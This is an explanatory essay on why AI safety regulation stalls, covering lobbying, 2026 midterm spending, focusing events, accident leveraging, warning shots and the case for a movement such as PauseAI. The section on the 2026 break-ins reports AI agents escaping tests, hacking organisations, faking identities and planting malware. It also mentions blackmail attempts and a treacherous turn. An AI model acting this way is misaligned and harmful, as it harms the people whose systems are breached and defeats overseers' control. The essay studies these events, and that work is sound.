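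Gilens and Page measured what people favoured but not how strongly they felt about it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually wins on technical questions that few voters follow, because politicians depend on its expertise and voters don't punish them for deferring to it. Those advantages shrink once voters care strongly about an issue. Most voters paid little attention to AI regulation until 2026, so on Culpepper's account the industry's early success does not show that it would still win if voters cared more.

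Voters may want more from politicians on AI than they are getting. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about jobs and automation rather than extinction. Among respondents who were shown no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 66% expected AI to reduce employment. Yet parties in Europe and the United States gave the subject little space in their programmes or on social media.

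Battiston and colleagues also showed some respondents an invented politician's statement about automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But the optimistic and balanced statements each made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and the researchers concluded that making AI a political issue changes people's policy views while reducing their engagement. A party strategist could reasonably decide that a speech about AI would win agreement but few volunteers. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. That share of the US population would be 6.8 million signatures, but the researchers gave respondents the link, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

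### Who talks to officials?

In *Generative Influence* (2026), Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady of Public Citizen, a US consumer group that favours regulation, analysed five years of lobbying disclosures filed with the House of Representatives. They found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Their share of all federal lobbyists rose from 11% to 26%. Many lobbyists have several clients, so there were 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs in 2025, and 82% of the clients in those pairs were companies or their trade associations. The US Chamber of Commerce used 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

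Tanglis and O'Grady's figures include anyone who reported lobbying even once on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, and most of these people also work on other subjects. Some of them want more regulation, such as a publisher's lobbyist seeking tougher copyright rules for AI companies. The number of lobbyists can't establish Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026), though spending is at best a rough guide to effort.

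Research on other subjects suggests that this money buys access more reliably than it buys laws. In an experiment Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described those members as donors. But Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side won only slightly more often. Most often policy did not change, which benefits an industry that has few rules and wants to avoid new ones.

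British ministers also meet technology companies often. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, the Labour government's first six months. Senior officials held another 47 meetings with those companies, and two industry groups had 24 with ministers. These meetings averaged about six a week in total, though many must have concerned the companies' other business, such as Amazon's warehouses or Apple's phones.

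Government logs list the stated purpose of each meeting. In January 2025, Peter Kyle, the minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), met Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft and Google about the objectives of the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which came out within days, according to DSIT (2025). In October 2025 his successor, Liz Kendall, met CoreWeave about AI infrastructure and Universal Music Group about AI and copyright, according to DSIT (2026). A minister planning an AI strategy has to talk to the people who build AI. It is not possible to tell from the logs whether those people changed the plan, but critics of the industry seldom get as many chances to influence such plans.

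Public pressure could offset this unequal access without ending it. A minister who knows voters are watching has a reason to meet independent scientists and to refuse some of what companies ask for. But few voters will read the records of these meetings, so campaigners would need to follow the drafting of a law as patiently as lobbyists do.

### What did campaign money achieve in the 2026 midterms?

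Two rival parts of the AI industry spent heavily on the November elections, mainly through super PACs, US groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, wants binding safeguards and received $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, by the count in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). However, Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donations on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge,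 2026).

Their most expensive fight was in June, over the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Estimates of their combined spending range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

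Leading the Future's wider record in the primaries looked better. At the time of CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their nominations, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. But super PACs can get such results by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, which Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, calls a "back the winners" strategy. Her *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied. In 2026 Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

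Such groups gain influence largely by frightening politicians who have not yet crossed them. Fairshake claimed credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, but he won. White argues that members of Congress now have less to fear from these groups. Gage reports the following general election results for the three main AI networks.

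| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic's leaders and researchers, among others | Binding rules for the leading labs | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

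Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Super PACs that favour regulation spent $44.4 million to the other side's $27.9 million, by Gage's figures. People who work in AI supplied much of the money on both sides. Olson's argument assumes that companies in an industry want the same thing, which is why a simple reading of it would wrongly predict that the other side would spend more. The public gained some rich allies, who could stop giving, rather than overcoming its free-riding problem.

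It is hard to tell from the results how many votes the money changed. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates the anti-industry groups opposed were Republicans. The Democrats that Public First backed would often have won without its help. The Republicans it backed mostly lost, so party explains the results better than AI policy does.

There is better evidence that AI as a subject influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll reported by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is far above the 1% in Gallup's September poll, but NBC asked about the subject directly, which makes people more likely to say it mattered. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, so they probably thought voters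 cared about the issue.

Axios reported in June that some of the AI industry's own political spending had made the technology more visible to voters (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). By October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, once Trump's press secretary, wrote that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should put the White House accord into law (Spicer, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). His article is a small sign that losing votes can change what a party's advisers recommend, even when its president opposes legislation.

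The companies can also keep influence more cheaply by donating to the leaders of both parties. Citation Needed, White's newsletter, lists $108,887 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Both hold safe seats, so the donors presumably wanted access or goodwill whichever party won.

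### The fear that China will win

As of August 2026, many politicians who accept the warnings about AI still oppose American limits, arguing that China would carry on. Trump made the same argument at the UN, and the industry uses it too. Tanglis and O'Grady report that the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google, promises to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China".

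The argument for racing China can be sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down for a year would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 6%, but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20% to 40%. The United States should then slow down only if it considers loss of control more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Most people would say human extinction is that bad. But if slowing down cut the chance of losing control only from 1% to 0.9%, loss of control would have to be more than 200 times as bad. So two politicians who feel the same about China can still disagree about racing because they disagree about the risk.

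The United States gives up much less by slowing down if China slows down as well, so fear of China is a much better argument against a unilateral halt than against negotiating. Trump used it against both. Someone who expects Beijing to cheat could defend that position, but would need to explain why no inspection could catch the cheating.

Voters also can't easily check claims about a race. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was far ahead. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt this "missile gap", but much of his evidence was secret, and a president who denies that a rival is ahead sounds complacent.

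Public pressure could probably make American politicians more willing to negotiate, and perhaps less afraid of looking weak if they do. It has much less influence on China's leaders, who face no competitive elections. American support for limits may also be weaker than polls suggest. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents wanted safety standards even if these slowed development, but did not ask what they would think if China did not slow down.

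### The hope of investment and growth

Companies can influence a government without lobbying it. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" because governments need private investment to provide jobs and tax revenue. Officials therefore worry about how a company will react even before it contacts them. A minister can also open a new data centre before the next election, but has no visible result to show voters from making AI safer.

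Britain is a clear example. Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the Action Plan to raise growth and improve public services. Kyle asked Hassabis to "sense check" the government's AI policy, according to The Citizens' *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025). Britain had promised binding rules for companies like the one Hassabis runs. Kyle may well have wanted honest technical advice, but a government courting investors has to consider how strict rules will look to them.

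Local campaigners have shown that voters can outweigh promises of investment. In November 2026 they won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Merchant reports that residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into their city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large data centres seeking tax breaks. Their representatives now know that they can lose votes over a data centre. But these campaigns do little directly to make AI safer, since a company turned away by one town can build in another. National politicians would need to hear from voters that they could also lose votes over AI testing and oversight, but these issues don't involve a local building site that residents can oppose.

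### Too few specialists in government

Even determined legislators need people who can tell whether a rule would work. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on scientific questions, and AI companies can pay specialists far more than governments do. Staff who lack expertise or time turn to lobbyists. In 2006 Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which interest groups supply friendly politicians with research and draft text that their offices could not produce themselves. A politician who wants to regulate AI but whose allies have few experts gets much less of this help than one who doesn't want to regulate it.

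Public pressure is a poor way to give governments the expertise they lack. Voters rarely march for better civil service salaries, and they cannot supply the expertise themselves. Fewer than a quarter of Battiston and colleagues' respondents knew that chatbots work by prediction. Pressure could still help persuade a finance ministry to pay for specialists, and governments can recruit them, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute. But this would take longer than passing a resolution, and loud demands for action could produce a bad law if they came before the specialists were in place.

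### The cost of being early and wrong

Acting alone to prevent an AI disaster is risky for a politician's career, even when it is right for the country. Suppose a senator believes there is a 1% chance of such a disaster each year and finds that alarming. Over a six-year term, there is still a 94% chance that none will happen even if the senator does nothing. If none happens, a law to prevent one will look unnecessary at the next election, and its critics can point to every product it delayed. If a disaster does happen without the law, the senator will share the blame with everyone else who did nothing.

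Officials have been punished for acting early. In 1976, US authorities prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came. The new administration then removed David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, who had recommended mass vaccination in the face of real uncertainty, using the information available. People who remember what happened to him, or to Bachelot in France, have a reason to wait until they are more certain, which may be too late with a dangerous technology.

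Public pressure could do more to reduce career risk than to remove any of the other obstacles. If voters demand a safety law, a politician who backs it can get credit when it passes instead of waiting for a disaster that may never come. A large campaign also means cautious politicians don't have to act alone, which is roughly why one European legislator asked campaigners for public support. The 2026 results offer some encouragement. Bores lost, but Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. Both ran as Democrats in liberal cities, so their results are little guide to how a Republican who backed the same laws would fare in a closely divided state.

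## Would a serious AI accident close the gap?

Serious, visible damage from AI may or may not push politicians to act, though many people who have given up on expert warnings expect it to. Some disasters break years of deadlock, but others change surprisingly little. COVID-19 killed millions of people and still left most pandemic preparedness unfunded. The response to a disaster depends partly on the kind of harm it does and partly on what campaigners and officials have ready when it happens.

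### How a disaster leads to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland compared four kinds: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a focusing event is also rare, concentrates its harm on one area or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Officials and companies therefore have no chance to settle the problem quietly before outsiders ask questions.

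In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments act on some problems and ignore others. He thought three things develop largely independently: awareness of a problem, specialists' proposals for solving it, and the political situation, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. Governments usually act only when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a crisis can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who spend years promoting a proposal.

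Policy windows close quickly, most of them without a major change in policy. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can develop a solution, so advocates may need to have one ready. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that advocates who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

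The *Exxon Valdez* disaster led to a lasting law. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and television viewers saw volunteers trying to wash it off seabirds and otters. Birkland writes that public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress. The two chambers had disagreed mainly about whether a federal law on oil spills should override stricter state laws, and they settled this in the states' favour. In August 1990 they passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against. It made shipowners liable for much more of the damage, required new tankers to have double hulls, and financed a clean-up fund that Congress had created in 1986 but left empty.

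The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, led to no comparable law. It released little radiation, and researchers found no clear harm to anyone's health. Birkland attributes the weaker result to these intangible effects and to an already highly polarised political debate over nuclear power. Opponents thought the accident proved that reactors were unsafe, while supporters could answer that the containment building had protected the public. Regulators still tightened their rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body, so a disaster can make a technology safer without producing a major law.

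### Survival stories and the hope of a ban

Some philosophers think an AI accident might help to save humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

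- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity collectively bans the research that would lead to it.
- In the alignment story, people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals give it no reason to destroy them.
- In the oversight story, some of these systems do have that goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

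Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails:

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t, c, a and o are the chances that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the earlier layers have failed. The risk of destruction is 6.25% if every layer has a 50% chance and about 66% if every layer has a 10% chance. They also imagine someone who puts most hope in a ban and gives the four layers chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which makes the risk about 48%. Doubling the chance of a ban to 60% would reduce the risk to 27%.

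The formula's accuracy depends on the guesses that go into it. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that there may be other ways to survive, such as friendly AI systems restraining hostile ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in their reply that the method strictly gives an upper limit on the risk, though they doubted that this limit was far too high.

A ban faces three obstacles. Governments disagree about the danger, the benefits of AI tempt them to continue, and each fears that a rival will carry on. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could help with the disagreement and the rivalry. It could convince governments that the danger is real, and would give them something obvious to agree on, such as banning the specific ability that caused the harm. They expect an accident to be more effective if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have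 avoided it by adjusting the system. A near-accident might be enough. But an accident large enough to make a ban likely is itself unlikely, and the small accidents that are likely to happen probably won't produce one.

Cappelen and colleagues' historical examples are weaker than they look, because the accidents hit technologies that had good substitutes. They credit the fire that destroyed the airship *Hindenburg* in 1937 with ending airship travel, and suggest that Three Mile Island halted the building of new nuclear plants in the United States. But aeroplanes were already about to replace airships, and American utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Cappelen and colleagues also note that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about 7 million, yet governments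 have not banned cars or the sources of the pollution. People who depend on AI for their work may come to tolerate its harms in the same way.

### Preventing accidents or making use of them

If accidents can lead to a ban on AI, preventing an accident may also prevent a ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe a "Crucial Scenario" in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban, but they don't conclude that people should never prevent accidents.

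This idea is disturbing because simple arithmetic could persuade someone not to prevent an accident. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people but raise the chance of a lasting ban by one percentage point. If the risk of extinction is 5% without a ban and zero with one, the accident would save an average of 4.1 million lives (0.01 × 0.05 × 8.2 billion). But nobody can measure how much an accident would change the chance of a ban, and it might even lower that chance if a frightened government raced to build stronger AI.

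*Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, compares the choice with one that social movements have long faced, in which reducing harm now could make it harder to remove the cause later. Socialists have argued about whether better conditions under capitalism would make workers less willing to replace it. Civil rights activists worried that gradual reforms would weaken their movement's momentum, and some animal activists oppose larger cages because they want to abolish animal farming altogether.

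Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. If an AI system killed a small number of people, companies could call it a fixable technical glitch. After a near-existential accident, it might be too late to regain control. A useful accident would have to fall between these two, and nobody can arrange for one of that severity.

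Cappelen and colleagues replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, which typically involves knowingly failing to prevent harm when others expect you to help. They want people to be ready to press for a ban after an accident that happens anyway. This answers the objection as it applies to preparation. But they also suggested in their original article that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards, rather than licensing models before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents. A legislator who chose the weaker rule for that reason would be accepting avoidable deaths as a means to a ban, which is what Sterri and Skjelbred object to.

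Reporting near-accidents avoids much of this dilemma. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines did not hear about it, and six weeks later a TWA jet hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government then set up a confidential system for crews to report near misses. EU and California rules that require reporting of serious AI incidents could likewise reveal dangers before anyone is hurt, provided that officials publish enough of what they learn.

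Sterri and Skjelbred propose using the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch than an accident is, and trade unions have far more members than AI safety groups. But they think the shock would have to be rapid, so they suggest that campaigners might at first oppose policies that slow automation or soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious, that it could bring authoritarians to power, and that it might fail if the public found out. Cappelen and colleagues add that the Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, lost. They also argue that angry workers in one country have little influence on another's government, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it. Unions might well support limits on AI, but campaigners who had helped put union members out of work would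 make poor allies for them.

### Would a warning be clear enough?

A warning shot is an AI accident or near-accident that people survive and that alarms them enough to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares doubt that a clear one will come. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop in time. A related fear, which philosophers call a treacherous turn, is that an AI system could behave well while it was weak, to avoid being corrected, and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win.

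Any accident that people survived would therefore probably involve a much weaker AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect many people to draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. People can also get used to bad behaviour. By August 2025, AI systems in laboratory tests had tried to blackmail their operators and escape from servers, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". They think a slightly more competent escape attempt would seem like old news.

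Yudkowsky and Soares think a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people inside governments were ready for it. They compare this to the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and took the opportunity. This example fits Kingdon's theory, but it also shows that prepared people can use a crisis to pass a bad policy as easily as a good one.

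The public may also be too divided to agree on what a warning means. People who get their news from different sources may hear incompatible accounts of the same accident. They also fear different things about AI, from unemployment to extinction, so an event that alarms one group may seem irrelevant to another. In 1957, by contrast, Americans widely saw the Soviet satellite Sputnik as a sign that a rival had got ahead. Within a year Congress passed a large education bill, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But shared alarm can also make a country speed up, as it did after Sputnik. If the next shock were an impressive Chinese AI system, American politicians might well respond by removing limits on AI.

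### What the break-ins of 2026 changed

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own AI agents were responsible and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models have, and had looked for answers in other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then continued it.

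By 31 July Anthropic had said that its models had also left a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). On 5 August OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further escapes. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malicious software and another that broke into a real website. The British tests involved agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

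These incidents are evidence against the strictest version of the claim that no warning will come, since the agents misbehaved openly while they were too weak to do much damage. A stronger system could still hide its intentions. People can also fail to recognise a warning. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

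The break-ins met only some of Cappelen and colleagues' conditions for an accident that leads to a ban. AI agents clearly carried out the attacks, and similar cases at Anthropic and in Britain made it hard to blame one careless company. But the damage was slight, and OpenAI responded with a list of repairs: stronger isolation, less internet access, more monitoring and stricter alignment requirements. Those repairs are worth making, but they also make it easier to treat the break-ins as a fault in one company's testing rather than a reason to stop building stronger models.

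People disagreed from the start about what the incident showed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw it as proof that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender", while OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses first (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Hugging Face distributes open models and OpenAI sells closed ones, so each drew a lesson that suited its business. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted this kind of response, but they would have been less likely to predict OpenAI's later one. Security researchers and executives pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened (Fortune, 2026). In August it published a full report in which it called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and accepted that it might need to slow the growth of its models' abilities.

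The strongest reactions came from people who already took the danger seriously, such as Amodei and the lab employees who published a joint statement a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The wider public hardly reacted at first. When Gallup began its September interviews, six weeks after the disclosure, people still rarely named technology as a national problem.

Governments reacted in opposite ways. The signatories of Finland's appeal asked for mandatory testing, while Trump dismissed the danger. Even so, the promise on hacking in his White House accord and the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act closely match what had gone wrong over the summer, although some proposals for federal regulation predated the break-ins.

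It is too early to say that OpenAI's disclosure won't lead to a law. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and an AI law that took as long would pass in December 2027. But President George H. W. Bush was willing to sign the oil law, and nobody in Congress voted against the final text. Trump, by contrast, opposes federal AI legislation, and only one Republican backs the SAFE draft.

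## What is the argument for a movement, and does it hold?

A president who opposes AI legislation loses little by it while so few people choose a candidate on that issue. Some campaigners want to organise enough worried voters to change this before the next serious accident. PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, has made the fullest case for doing so. Da Rui and Fournes (2026), in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, argue roughly as follows:

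1. Researchers and advocates have already made a convincing case that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and policy specialists have drafted serious proposals for preventing one.
2. Politicians who accept this case still do nothing, because acting would cost them something and no group of voters would reward them for it.
3. An organised constituency would give them a reason to act.
4. Alarming events open brief opportunities for political change, so the constituency has to exist before the event.

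If all four premises are true, somebody should be building that constituency now. The case for giving PauseAI money also depends on whether PauseAI can build the constituency in time and keep it focused on preventing catastrophe.

### The politician who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes illustrate the problem with an imaginary briefing. An expert from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, explains the danger to a member of the European Parliament (MEP), who more or less believes it. But to act, she would have to fight an industry her own government is courting and get ahead of cautious colleagues. Her constituents write to her about other things, and she tells herself that if the danger mattered, they would be writing about it. In a second version, constituents have been writing to her about AI for six months, so she can agree to act.

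They say they encountered a real example at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They put this more strongly in their summary, describing an MEP who "could not act without public support". A politician who asks campaigners for support may be describing a real obstacle or politely declining, and one MEP is a very small sample.

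PauseAI wants an international pause treaty, and Da Rui and Fournes think this requires five things:

- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing
- enough agreement among experts and other elites that a pause is the responsible course
- enough political will in several major powers that refusing to cooperate looks unattractive
- a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
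- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

PauseAI aims to supply three of the five conditions (a public mandate, political will and readiness for a crisis) and leaves the other two to experts and policy groups. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only about 3%. The real odds should be better, because a large public mandate would also make political will more likely. Still, PauseAI could do its own part well and get no treaty if nobody had worked out how to inspect data centres.

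Da Rui and Fournes take their division of labour from Bill Moyer, an American activist who thought movements stall when one of four roles is missing. Citizens make a concern respectable, and in this case they include experts such as Hinton and Bengio. Reformers work inside institutions, as ControlAI does when it briefs politicians. Rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents organise citizens into a lasting force, the role PauseAI claims for itself. PauseAI holds only legal protests, meant to show how many people care. Da Rui and Fournes accept that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb.

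The argument for a movement also relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians when their supporters look respectable (worthiness), ask for the same thing (unity), are numerous (numbers) and are willing to give something up (commitment). Clumsy letters from voters therefore do little harm, because experts make the argument and the letters only have to show that people care. But PauseAI also has a tool that lets supporters send a politician a personalised email in under a minute, which increases the numbers but is poor evidence of commitment because it takes so little effort.

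### Earlier and rival versions

Holly Elmore, who now runs a separate organisation, PauseAI US, made an earlier case for a movement in 2023. She distinguished an "inside game" within companies and governments from an "outside game" of protest and public pressure, and thought people worried about AI were neglecting the outside game. She had worked in animal advocacy, where meat companies make concessions to moderate groups partly because the radical ones would be worse to deal with. She argued that AI companies would likewise be more willing to let in outside evaluators if the public were demanding something harsher. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but the break-ins of 2026 are at least as good an explanation as protests.

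Elmore also wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that companies had to show a model was safe before building it. "Pause AI" suited this aim because it is short and hard to misread. She thought legislators and specialists should write the detailed rules, and campaigners should show what the public wanted those rules to achieve.

Other campaigners argue from the defeat of SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Much of the industry fought the bill even though its supporters had asked for fairly little, and these campaigners conclude that moderation achieves nothing. They think a movement should make a pause in AI development respectable enough that ordinary safety laws look like a compromise. But moderation did achieve something a year later, when California passed SB 53, a weaker law, without a mass movement behind it.

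A different approach is to recruit organisations that already have members. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition includes two trade unions with about 1,000 members each, a university Democratic club and a student group. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety cannot match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Unions bring staff, money and phone lists that PauseAI would need years to build up. But union members joined to protect their pay and conditions, and will expect a say in what the coalition asks for. The Democratic club may also put Republicans off.

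### What have insiders achieved without a movement?

The main alternative to a movement is an insider strategy of seeking policy through briefings, research and contacts with officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists Biden's reporting order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act among this strategy's successes, but notes that Trump easily revoked the order.

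ControlAI's work in Britain is the best-documented example. It began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes briefing more than 70 politicians by the following May, usually with one colleague. By May 2026, 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Only about three staff did this work, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. lgonza and a colleague, who wrote that analysis, disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

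They rank ControlAI's campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, which is a little generous. It gained about 94 signatories a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the EU, and about 45 for Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, while the other two totals cover only Westminster. Without those 32, its rate falls to about 70 a year. That is still impressive for a cause few politicians had heard of, whereas most voters already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began.

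The same analysis by lgonza allows a rough comparison between briefings and public pressure. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least a thousand emails per signature. Meetings were a better way to get signatures, but PauseAI's claim is about what politicians do after they have agreed, which signature counts cannot test.

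Parliament's later response is more informative. In a January 2026 debate, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government refused, Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). ControlAI had drafted the bill, and backbenchers' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

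Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that in October the government was still struggling to agree how far its own rules should go. On 30 November Burnham told MPs to see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records that Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning him that companies were using AI to build their next models. That warning had come from the government's own specialists, without help from a mass movement.

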